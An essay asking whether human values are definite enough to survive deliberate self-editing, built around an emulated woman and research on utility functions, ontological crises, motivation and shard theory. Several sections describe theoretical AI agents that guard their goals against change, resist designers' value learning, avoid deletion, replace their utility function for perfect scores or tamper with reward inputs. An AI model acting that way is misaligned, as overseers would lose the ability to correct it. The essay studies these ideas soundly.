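# Whether human values are definite enough to be preserved under self-modification

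## The question and the terms it needs

People's values change over a lifetime, mostly without anyone choosing the change. Philosophers and AI researchers have studied the special case of deliberate change. The question here is whether human values are definite enough for a person who could edit their own mind to keep them through the edit. A value here is anything a person cares about for its own sake, in whatever form the mind holds it.

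Suppose that a computer program reproduces the brain of a woman named Ruth closely enough to think and act as she would. It also reproduces her tiredness, because that was part of how her brain worked, although she no longer has a body that needs sleep. By evening she is short with her daughter on the phone, and she hates it. The software would let her delete the tiredness. Before she does, she wants to know whether the edited Ruth will have the same values.

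Removing Ruth's fatigue would remove an obstacle to the patience she values, but it might also remove other things she values. The fatigue made her stop work at nine and listen to the radio in the dark, and she would have told anyone who asked that she loved those hours. Some of what she said in temper was also true, and a rested Ruth would have let it pass to keep the peace. Without the fatigue, she may give up both the radio and the complaints. It is unclear whether she valued the quiet evenings or whether wanting them was just part of being tired.

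Experiments support the link between tiredness and temper, though the link is looser than in the story. Krizan and Hisler (2018), in *Sleepy anger*, randomly assigned 142 people either to keep their usual sleep for two days or to go to bed two hours late and get up two hours early. The participants rated their anger during a task with unpleasant background noise. The short sleepers felt angrier, especially when they felt tired, according to Florida Tech's *370 Sleep & Anger*. Sleep Review's *Sleep Restriction Amplifies Anger* describes an experiment with 147 people in which rested people got used to the noise while short sleepers grew angrier. But *Consecutive Nights of Moderate Sleep Loss Does Not Affect Mood* followed 115 healthy young men through a week with between five and nine hours in bed each night, and the men with five hours were more fatigued than the men with nine, but no angrier.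 The noise may explain the difference. Perhaps tiredness makes people easier to provoke but doesn't make them angry unprovoked.

Fatigue may affect more than temper. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, found that 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work made people's choices about gains and losses less stable. So Ruth's edit could change how she handles money, which she never intended.

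Ruth's worry combines three separate questions. The first is whether there is anything definite to keep, since there may be no fact about whether she valued the quiet evenings or only needed them. The second is what would count as keeping it. If she did value the evenings, the test could be whether she still wants them afterwards or whether she approves of the change that ended them, and these tests can give different results. The third is whether she can keep it in practice. Even if she knew exactly what she wanted to keep, she might not be able to remove the fatigue without damaging something else.

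The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raises the practical worry in *Changing Emotions*, where he discusses the much larger edit of turning a man's brain into a woman's. A memory is a pattern recorded for particular neural circuits, and the edit would change those circuits, so someone might have to rewrite the memories too. On a smaller scale, Ruth might no longer remember what being tired was like, and so lose some of her sympathy for tired people.

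Preserving values is easier for an agent built around one written objective, because it only has to leave that objective unchanged. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines an argument that such an agent has a reason to do so, since a future self with the same goal will keep working towards it. Ruth has a mixture of different kinds of motives instead of a written objective.

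### Four kinds of motive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, as when Ruth prefers tea to coffee at breakfast. "Subjective" means that the evaluation is Ruth's own, so she can prefer tea without believing that tea is better for everyone. Preferences can have gaps. Someone who knows which of five objects she wants most has no need to rank the other four, and may never have done so.

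A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. If someone likes chocolate ice cream best, then vanilla, then strawberry, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe that ranking, and so do 8, 2 and 1. The difference between the two sets matters only when chance is involved, as when the person can have either a certain vanilla or a coin toss between chocolate and strawberry. In the standard theory, the expected utility of the toss is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. With the first set of numbers, the toss is worth (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, the same as the vanilla. With the second set, it is worth (8 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.5, so the person should take the toss.

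The numbers describe a pattern in choices, and the mind need not store that pattern as a list. *Utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that the same choices can fit more than one utility function, and that the agent may not represent any of them. Even if Ruth's choices fitted such a function perfectly, the function might not be written anywhere in the program that runs her.

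A drive is a motive whose strength depends on the state of the body. The smell of bread is very tempting before lunch and barely tempting afterwards, even though the person's opinion of bread hasn't changed. Fatigue is likewise a drive to rest. An emulated person can have drives as long as the program reproduces the signals that a body used to send.

A contextual heuristic is a learned tendency to favour certain actions only in situations like those where the person learned it. Someone who grew up in London looks right before stepping off a kerb. The habit does nothing in a field, and in Paris it makes them look the wrong way. It is useful because it works without any calculation about traffic, but it can persist after the conditions that made it sensible have changed.

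These definitions alone make Ruth's problem harder. She can't simply keep her values and throw out the rest, because a value may take any of these forms. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an essay about how people and AI systems revise their goals, treats curiosity as a heuristic, an easier substitute for calculating how much a piece of information is worth. A mind that could do the calculation directly, and had no fondness for the impulse, might reasonably delete it. Most people would not, because they have come to value being curious. On this account, one mind may value a mechanism that another could discard, so an editor could not tell whether to keep it just by looking at what it does.

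### What self-modification covers

Self-modification is a deliberate change by a mind to its own workings, whether through drugs, surgery, training or the editing of an emulated brain. Much of it is ordinary. Coffee is the present-day version of Ruth's edit, though its effect wears off within hours. In the comments on the online essay *Which Parts Are Me*, one reader remarks that people take Prozac without a second thought, though you might expect them to be frightened of changing their own minds. Another describes quitting smoking without drugs, by naming the craving "the beast" and learning to think "the beast is hungry" instead of "I want a cigarette". This was the last of five or six attempts, and it had lasted nearly ten years when the reader commented.

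The smoker had decided that the craving was no part of what they really wanted. Ruth would like to say the same about her fatigue. But the smoker could have changed their mind at any point and gone back, while a deletion might be final. Deletion would also be far more exact than drugs or surgery, which change what people feel and want but cannot yet remove a single motive cleanly.

Ruth's edit needs whole brain emulation, which does not exist. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish an emulation, which has all the relevant properties of the original, from a simulation, which has only some. Ruth is what they call a person emulation, an emulation of one particular person's mind. Her question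 about the fatigue compares the emulated Ruth before the edit with the emulated Ruth after it, so it arises whether or not she is the same person as the woman who was scanned.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, if they had a complete database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If they are right, Ruth could have the power to alter any connection in her brain long before anybody knew which connections made her short-tempered. Commenters on *Which Parts Are Me* disagree about what people should do with such a power. One compares it to a loaded gun in the hands of a two-year-old, and another promises to make the changes personally, whatever the risk.

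Sandberg and Bostrom called emulation a theoretical technology in 2008, and for human beings it still is one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts an adult fruit fly at about 140,000 neurons and a human being at about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, an emulation needs recordings of the brain's activity, a reconstruction of its wiring and a digital model of the whole. The fly's wiring is now well mapped. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*, and within days people were posting videos of a virtual fly playing a video game. Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that flies have still not been uploaded. The map gives the number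 of connections between neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how the individual neurons respond. The maker of the game demonstration admitted that it had learned one track and could not play others.

Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) joined the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a model of a fly's body, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked much like a fly, but it taught them nothing about either animal. Similarly, a program that talked exactly like Ruth might have lost some of her values in the copying, before anyone edited it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. Until then Ruth is a thought experiment. She is useful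 because she can make a change in one clean step that people now make slowly and approximately.

### Changes of belief and changes of value

What a person wants can change while their values stay the same. Suppose someone plans to buy orange juice but stays home after hearing that the shop has run out. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* uses this case to explain the standard theory, in which the news changes what the person expects from the trip but not how much they like juice. The simple economic model of choice in *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* works the same way. A person ranks some foods, and when circumstances rule one out, they take the best of the rest without changing the ranking.

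Now suppose that the person has stopped liking juice. This is a change of value, but from the outside it can look the same as a change of belief about whether the shelf is empty. Give the juice a utility of 10 and the effort of the trip a utility of −2, and let the chance of finding juice on the shelf be 0.9. The trip is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, against 0 for staying at home. If the shelf is certainly empty, the trip is worth 0 × 10 − 2 = −2. If the shelf is probably full but the person no longer likes juice at all, the trip is worth 0.9 × 0 − 2, which is also −2. The person stays at home in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to offer the person a free glass of juice and see whether they drink it.

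In people the line is harder to draw than the arithmetic suggests, partly because means can become ends. The essay's shopper at first drives to the shop only for the groceries, but after a hundred trips may have grown fond of the road and would miss it after moving to another city. Nothing they learned about groceries explains that fondness. People also come to care about more people. Someone who saw no reason to mind slavery, because the slaves were strangers, may come to think it matters. Arguments and facts may have played a part, but the person also now cares about those strangers. News can also change what someone wants without giving them a reason to want it. After a death in the family, a person may lose their taste for parties, though the parties are no worse than before.

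A single change can also have two reasonable descriptions. A person who thought they loved orange juice discovers that they dislike most brands. They may have always wanted a certain flavour and learned which cartons contain it, or they may have corrected a mistaken belief about their own utility function. Decision theory can accommodate this uncertainty, and can add preferences about how one's preferences should change. The essay expresses doubt that such additions capture how people revise their values, a process it describes as messier and more dependent on accident.

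Ruth's evenings with the radio can be interpreted in the same two ways. If she stops wanting them after the edit, she may say she has discovered that she never cared for them and was only tired. She may be right, but she could sincerely say the same thing if she had cared for them and the edit had made her stop.

### Three broad answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that can be closed in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. Views about values in general divide in roughly the same way. On one view, values are definite enough once a person has reflected on them under improved conditions, which philosophers call idealization, so Ruth could in principle find out whether the evenings mattered to her. On another, values are too indefinite for "the same values" to mean much, and her question has no answer. On the third, values are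 partly definite and the rest has to be chosen. Ruth's love for her daughter might be settled, while she would have to decide whether the evenings mattered.

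## Preserving a fixed objective

Ruth's problem is easier to see when we compare her with a program whose values are completely definite. The program has a fixed objective, meaning a single utility function that stays the same while the program learns and changes. The function counts the books in the program's care, so a hundred books are worth 100 and an empty shelf is worth 0. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the function.

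### Omohundro's argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from the previous year, argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would protect its utility function. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent has a goal and takes the actions that it predicts will best achieve it.
2. Some of those actions change the agent's own software or hardware, and it can foresee their effects.
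3. A later version of the agent will act on whatever utility function it has by then.
4. The agent compares possible futures using the function it has now.

The agent will therefore normally reject a new function, because a later version of itself with a different goal would do less for the present one. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that might acquire the goal of burning books, through a mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion. Suppose it keeps 100 books if it refuses the arsonist's edit and none if it accepts. By its present function, refusing scores 100 and accepting scores 0, so it refuses. The edited agent would give the fire a high score, but that score doesn't count because the agent decides using its present function. For the same reason, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

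A system may resist a new goal even when it isn't the opposite of the old one. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot that would resist being changed to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning things a system will do unless something counteracts them, not bodily motives such as fatigue.

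The agent protects its function only because doing so usually leads to more books. If changing the function would lead to more books, the agent has the same reason to change it. Suppose the owner will delete the program unless it also learns to value empty shelf space, and the edited program would keep 60 of the books. The program accepts because 60 books are better than none. Omohundro gives similar cases, such as a system short of resources that takes payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. An agent might also adopt a taste for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, and let its enemies know so that they leave it alone. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) adds the case of an agent with a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

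The agent would even risk losing its objective if it expected to keep more books by doing so. Suppose an edit would let it keep 150 books, but with a 1 per cent chance of turning it into a book-burner that keeps none. It expects to keep 0.99 × 150 = 148.5 books with the edit and 100 without it, so it makes the edit.

### What counts as the same objective

Two utility functions express the same objective if one is the other multiplied by a positive number, with or without a constant added. In symbols, v = a × u + b, where a is greater than 0. The ice-cream numbers 3, 2 and 1 become 11, 9 and 7 after doubling and adding 5. The coin toss between chocolate and strawberry is now worth (11 + 7) ÷ 2 = 9, still the same as vanilla. Every other choice also stays the same. Changing the numbers to 8, 2 and 1 would change the objective, because the toss would then be worth more than vanilla. Multiplying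 by a negative number would reverse the ranking.

An agent passes this test if its function stays exactly the same, whatever else changes, including its hardware, its methods and its intermediate aims. Bostrom points out that the argument for keeping goals covers only final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. He also imagines software agents that swap memories and redesign their personalities, and suggests that keeping the same goals might be a large part of what survival means for them. Such an agent could forget its whole past and still preserve its values perfectly by this test, but few people would say the same of Ruth if she forgot her daughter.

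### Three ways of scoring a change

An agent with a written utility function will not necessarily keep it. Everitt and colleagues show this with a model in which the agent chooses, at each time step, an action in the world and the utility function that its next version will have. It then receives an observation. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ (gamma) below 1 makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, the next step counts for 0.9 as much as this one, and the step after that for 0.81. The highest possible total is 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 10 in this example.

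The agent picks the action with the highest expected total. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to calculate that total, which they call value functions. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. If it expects to score 0.5 per step by playing chess, its total for continuing to play is 5. Its total is 10 if it replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score, so it does this and then has no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues prove that no other course of action can score higher by the hedonistic measure. They warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, and might be hard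 to stop.

An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, but it predicts the future as if its current self would keep making the decisions. It therefore expects to earn 5 with or without the edit. Since it is indifferent to the edit, it may accidentally change itself into something that plays terribly.

A realistic agent also judges the edit by its present function, but it predicts how the edited agent would behave. An agent that gets a perfect score for any move has no reason to choose good ones. If careless play earned 0.1 per step, the edit would be worth about 1, and the realistic agent would refuse it.

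Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for realistic agents. If the first version of an agent chooses perfectly by its original utility function, every later version it turns itself into will too, in all the situations it reaches. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, for instance, as long as the new code serves the original function equally well. The proof requires that the agent know how its actions will modify it, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications. The result covers only changes the agent makes to its own function. An outsider could still alter the function, and the agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins.

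A realistic agent may also resist changes that its designers want. They might want its utility function to improve as it learns what people want, but Everitt and colleagues note that if learning changes the function itself, a realistic agent will have a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. A fifteen-year-old who reasoned this way, and had the means, would keep the same values for life.

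Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to one's goals, because the agent can pursue the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards. This doesn't affect the proof, because a realistic agent decides about the edit while it still has the old function, and the edit scores badly by that function. But if Southan and colleagues are right, merely having a goal doesn't require an agent to judge the future by it, so an agent that does must have been designed or evolved to do so.

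### Errors that accumulate

The result for realistic agents assumes perfect choices, but real systems make mistakes. Suppose that each time an agent rewrites itself there is a small probability p that it alters its utility function without noticing, that these errors are independent, and that nothing repairs them. The chance that the function survives n rewrites is then (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 0.37 for a million rewrites and about 5 × 10^−435 for a billion. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites, p would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

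Stored copies and error correction can make p extremely small. But an error that gets past them is likely to last, because by Omohundro's argument the altered agent has a reason to protect the wrong function.

An agent can also accumulate such risks knowingly. Suppose the book-lover can repeat its gamble, and each edit multiplies its collection by 1.5 but has a 1 per cent chance of making it burn every book. Each edit raises the expected number of books by almost half, so the agent accepts every time. After a thousand edits, the chance that it still wants to keep books is about 1 in 23,000, even though it followed its objective at every step.

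Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, add imperfect choice to the model of Everitt and colleagues. Their agent does not always find the best action, but at the start its expected total is within a small amount ε (epsilon) of the best possible. They prove that its modifications may make it much worse over time. In the worst case, its expected loss from step t onwards is about ε ÷ γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where the agent achieves nothing.

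The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A large loss far ahead counts for little at the first step, so it fits within the small error allowed there. If γ is 0.99, the best possible total is 100. If ε is 0.01, a ten-thousandth of that, the limit on the loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500 and the full 100 after about 920. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, which not every such agent would reach. They point out that someone who cared only about the discounted total, as seen from the start, would have lost at most ε. The decline matters to people who care about the later steps and used discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

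Other imperfections do not build up in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, then with the same discount factor it can lose at most 2 out of 100, and that limit doesn't grow over time. If the agent's probabilities are off by 0.01 instead, the limit is much higher, at 99.5 out of 100, but it doesn't grow either. In both cases the agent keeps doing what is best by its own slightly mistaken standard, so it has no reason to turn itself into something worse by that standard. In this model, small lapses in pursuing the right objective can eventually do more damage than perfect pursuit of a slightly wrong one.

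### When the objective's concepts disappear

An agent can also copy its utility function perfectly and still lose its objective. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology, its model of what the world contains. The agent knows classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The utility function is unchanged, but it no longer assigns a number to anything in the agent's model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Rescaling can't show whether a new function matches the old one, because the two apply to different outcomes.

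Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to affect the world, and the agent might manipulate its inputs instead, for instance by warming its thermometer rather than the room.

De Blanc instead proposes a translation between models with a finite number of states. In such a model, each action moves the world from one hidden state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. The translation is a table that gives, for each state in the new model, the probabilities that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

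De Blanc finds the table together with a second one that translates in the opposite direction, adjusting both so that each model can be used to reproduce the other's predictions. One can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best pair of tables has the smallest total mismatch.

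He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A program searched for the best tables from ten random starting points. In the best result, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, the second place to the old second and the fourth to the old third. The middle place corresponded to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other place got 0, as most people would expect.

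The answer would have been less obvious if the goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. De Blanc's table would then give a utility of 1 to the new fourth place, which is next to the right end, and 0.496 to the middle place, which is third from the left. In the old corridor, a single place fit both descriptions, so the agent never had to distinguish between them. The old objective doesn't determine which one the agent should now prefer. So even a fully written utility function may leave a question open once the agent's picture of the world changes.

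De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests finding out how people solve the same problem. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, doubts that they have solved it. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house until a prankster gives it a world model based on particle physics. The new model contains no coins, so the robot's utility function has nothing to apply to and the robot crashes. People's everyday model is also far from physics. In it, oneself, other people and lifeless matter are basic kinds of thing, and pain is almost a label attached to a person.

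People can learn physics and still act on their values. One commenter on Dai's essay remarks that apples are no harder to eat once you know they are made of atoms. According to Dai, people keep their everyday model, along with the values defined in its terms, and use physics only for particular predictions. That works well now, but Dai doubts that it would work in a world where people had countless copies of themselves or merged into group minds. Ruth could face the problem as soon as someone ran her program twice, because she wants to be the one who talks to her daughter and her everyday model allows for only one "me".

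It is hard to say whether anyone has come through such a crisis with their values intact. *Ontological crisis*, a LessWrong reference entry, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences. Dai considers this a mild case at most, because a world without God still contains oneself, other people and matter. Dai also raises the possibility that human values have no principled translation into physics. Another commenter thinks the problem is more likely to be too many acceptable translations than too few. The corridor example supports this view, since the old third place has two reasonable successors.

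### What a human being lacks

A human being fails to meet most of the conditions that let an agent keep a fixed objective:

- People cannot reliably predict what an edit would do to them. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows how each action will modify it, whereas Ruth doesn't know what else her fatigue supports.
- People often fail to choose what is best by their own standards. Real artificial agents have this fault too, and the ability to modify oneself can make it worse over time.
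- People do not always judge the future by their present values. Someone may choose a change because their later self will be more content, which is close to hedonistic scoring. If Ruth decided only by how pleased the rested Ruth would be, she could justify deleting almost anything.
- People value things that they define in the terms of an everyday model of the world, and an emulated person might soon find that the model no longer fits.
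- People do not know exactly what their values are. Bostrom suggests that this may often be why they seem happy to let their values drift. Someone who is still finding out what they want has a reason not to fix the current version in place.
- People have no separate utility function that they could leave alone while changing the rest. Omohundro expects a system whose goals lie buried in its workings to write them out clearly before it modifies itself. Ruth could try to do the same, but her brain may not contain a single objective for her to write out.

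## How human motives work without a single objective

Even if Ruth's brain contains no single objective, something must produce her choices. Researchers have traced human motives to bodily drives, habits built by reward, concepts that carry feelings, and goals that people read into their own past behaviour. A person may well have all of these, but each would give Ruth something different to protect when she deletes her fatigue.

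### Wanting and liking

People usually want what they like, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain produces wanting and liking separately. Liking is the pleasure of a taste or an experience. Wanting is the pull towards it, as in appetite or craving, rather than a considered wish. The smell of food can trigger wanting in someone who wasn't hungry a minute earlier. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) points out that some interventions suppress wanting or liking without affecting the other.

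Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a change in the body could make an animal want something it had only ever found disgusting. They trained 12 rats with a metal lever that came out of the wall with a sound, after which a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, which they liked, and a third by nothing.

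After at least 50 of these pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of severe salt deficiency, a state new to all of them. The next day the levers appeared again, at first without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, though the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs had not simply made them more eager to chew any metal lever.

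When the rats finally got the salt water, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they like a taste. These reactions were 40 times as common as on any earlier day. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, the lever attracted them much less.

Robinson and Berridge explain the reversal with a formula. If we leave out a term for later rewards, the strength of the want is r + log κ, where r is the value the rat has learned for the lever and κ (kappa) depends on the present state of its body and brain. Normally κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the want equals r. Suppose r is −2 and salt deficiency raises κ to 100. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the want rises from −2 to about 2.6. The rat remembers the same bad experiences, but it now approaches the lever.

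Bodily states do not change every motive so quickly. *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, an essay on the neuroscience of motivation, compares this result with an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. The essay suggests that the delay matters, because the salt water arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, while the thirsty rats had to press a lever and then walk over to drink. In a related experiment, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom opened the flap in front of the food.

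How strongly an animal wants something now is therefore a poor guide to what it values, because the want can reverse overnight. The rats' disposition to want salt when they lacked it was more stable. They had it all along, but anyone who watched them in ordinary life would have seen only disgust. Ruth may also have dispositions that nothing in her life has triggered, and an editor could delete them without anyone noticing. If she resembles the rats, removing her fatigue might also end some of her motives sooner than others. She might immediately stop wanting to sit in the armchair but still keep her evenings free out of habit.

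Keeping what Ruth likes and ignoring what she merely wants may not be safer, because liking can also depend on the state of the body, as the rats' liking for salt water did. If Ruth enjoys the radio only when she is tired, she would not discover this by spending a quiet evening fully rested. The enjoyment is still real, and the edit would end it.

### Heuristics built by reward

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that human values are heuristics that depend on context, which they call shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time the person develops a general tendency to seek the friend's company. Pope and Turner call all such tendencies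 values, including ones that other people would call desires.

*Shard Theory*, a later assessment of shard theory, recounts the theory's main example, a baby who enjoys juice. An innate circuit produces a reward when the baby tastes something sweet. At first the baby gets juice by accident, and the reward strengthens the brain activity that came just before, such as whatever made the baby reach for the pouch. The baby is then more likely to reach the next time it sees a pouch. Later rewards strengthen the habit of looking around for the pouch, and later still the habit of working out where it might be. By then the thought of juice is enough to activate these habits, so they can influence a plan to crawl into the next room.

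A child has many heuristics, and they often favour different plans. Pope and Turner describe the heuristics as bidding. Each active heuristic makes some plans more likely and others less likely, and the plan with the most support wins.

Bidding can protect a heuristic from removal, even one that has nothing to do with self-preservation. Suppose someone considers an edit that would remove their love of juice. They foresee a future with less juice, and the juice heuristic counts against the edit as it would count against pouring the juice away. Omohundro's book-loving agent keeps its goal for a similar reason, but its decision depends entirely on a single utility function, while a person's depends on which heuristics are active at the time.

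Suppose Ruth considers an edit to herself that would make her more patient but end her evenings with the radio. In the morning, her concern for her daughter adds 3 to her support for the plan and her love of the radio subtracts 1, so she is in favour. At nine in the evening, with the radio on, her love of it subtracts 5 and she is against. Some heuristics don't count against a plan to remove them. A fear of spiders responds to spiders, not to the idea of losing the fear, so a person can calmly book therapy to remove it.

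If Pope and Turner are right, Ruth has to preserve a large collection of heuristics and the situations that activate them. Being tired may be one of those situations. The edit could leave every connection behind her love of the radio intact, so someone inspecting her brain would find only the fatigue missing. But she might never feel that love again, because nothing would activate it.

Some early readers objected that the true parts of the theory were already known, mainly from research that treats the brain as a system for predicting its inputs and from older models of the mind as a group of agents. The idea of bidding does have precedents. Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* (2017) describes how a lamprey, a jawless fish, chooses between actions such as mating and fleeing. Different regions of its brain promote different actions, and a structure called the striatum selects the one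 with the strongest signal. Such precedents make the theory less original but, if anything, make its outline more believable.

Genetics poses a more serious problem for Pope and Turner's view that people learn their values with the help of fairly simple innate reward circuits. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replies in *The heritability of human values* that many values are partly heritable. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent, meaning that genetic differences account for about that share of the variation between the people studied. Heritability also often rises with age, though one might expect it to fall as people accumulate experience.

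Pope and Turner answer that their theory concerns how genes influence values, not how much. They think genes cannot directly make a person afraid of death, because each brain learns the concept of death and genes cannot specify where in the brain that concept will be, but genes can influence what a person finds rewarding. Another participant in the discussion uses this to explain why heritability rises with age. A sheltered child may be disposed to like authoritarian ideas but not come across any until adulthood.

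This answer removes the contradiction but makes the theory harder to test. Pope and Turner say the theory rules out extreme genetic determinism but doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability. The answer also means Ruth has more to preserve. If an editor kept all her heuristics but altered her reward circuits, she would have the same values on the day of the edit but might later learn to care about different things.

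### Concepts that carry feelings

Sotala wanted a definition of human values that would help AI systems learn them, and doubted that choices alone could provide one. In one test, three-year-olds can point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and they get the tray they didn't point at. They understand the rule but often point at the five treats anyway. An observer who relied on their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

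Sotala's definition comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from reward, where the "value" of a situation is the reward an agent can expect to get from it later. Sotala suggests that the human brain stores these expectations partly as feelings attached to concepts. On this view, a person's values are concepts that cover situations in which they have been rewarded, each with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that depends on the context. For example, someone who becomes frightened while out alone at night may suddenly dislike a route that usually feels comfortable.

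Feelings can spread from one concept to another. Suppose a glass of juice is worth 10, and each earlier step toward getting it is worth 0.9 times as much as the next. Being in the shop is then worth 9, and driving there is worth 8.1. Bad feelings spread in the same way. Someone who fears snakes may start refusing invitations to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation where they might be invited.

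This helps explain how means become ends, as with the shopper who grew fond of the road to the shop. The arithmetic explains why the road felt good while it led to groceries, but not why the shopper would still miss it after moving away, since a simple learner would lower the road's value to 0 once it led to nothing. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* suggests that human brains often merge different values into a single sense that something is valuable. If so, the shopper would have no separate record that the road mattered only because of the groceries.

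Sotala distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal when they no longer lead to the original reward, from intrinsic values, which stay appealing even then. Ruth may have first liked the radio because it came with rest. To find out whether she now likes it for itself, she would have to see whether it still appealed to her when she didn't need rest, and she might not know that until she had made the edit.

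To preserve her values in Sotala's sense, Ruth would have to keep her concepts and the way each of them feels in different contexts. With only a list of her present preferences, she wouldn't know how to apply them when the world changed. Under American law, landowners once controlled everything above their land to an indefinite height, which would have made every transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because it hardly weakened the landowners' position and made air travel possible. Someone who knew only that landowners preferred unlimited control could not have worked this out.

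Sotala acknowledges that the definition is too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as when an addict takes a drug while wishing not to want it. Sotala concentrates on liking because wants without liking seem closer to compulsions, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. The feelings don't have to produce a consistent ranking, since the order in which a person considers their dilemmas may affect which feelings prevail.

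### Goals read into past behaviour

Sotala's definition and shard theory both treat values as the result of past rewards. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) suggests that people also create values by interpreting themselves. A baby starts with built-in tendencies, such as crying and looking at faces. As the child grows, it in effect asks what a consistent agent that behaved this way would have been trying to achieve. It adopts the answer as a goal and pursues it more deliberately, which leads to new behaviour that the child can interpret in turn. Someone who has helped a neighbour a few times may conclude that they care about the neighbour, and so come to care more.

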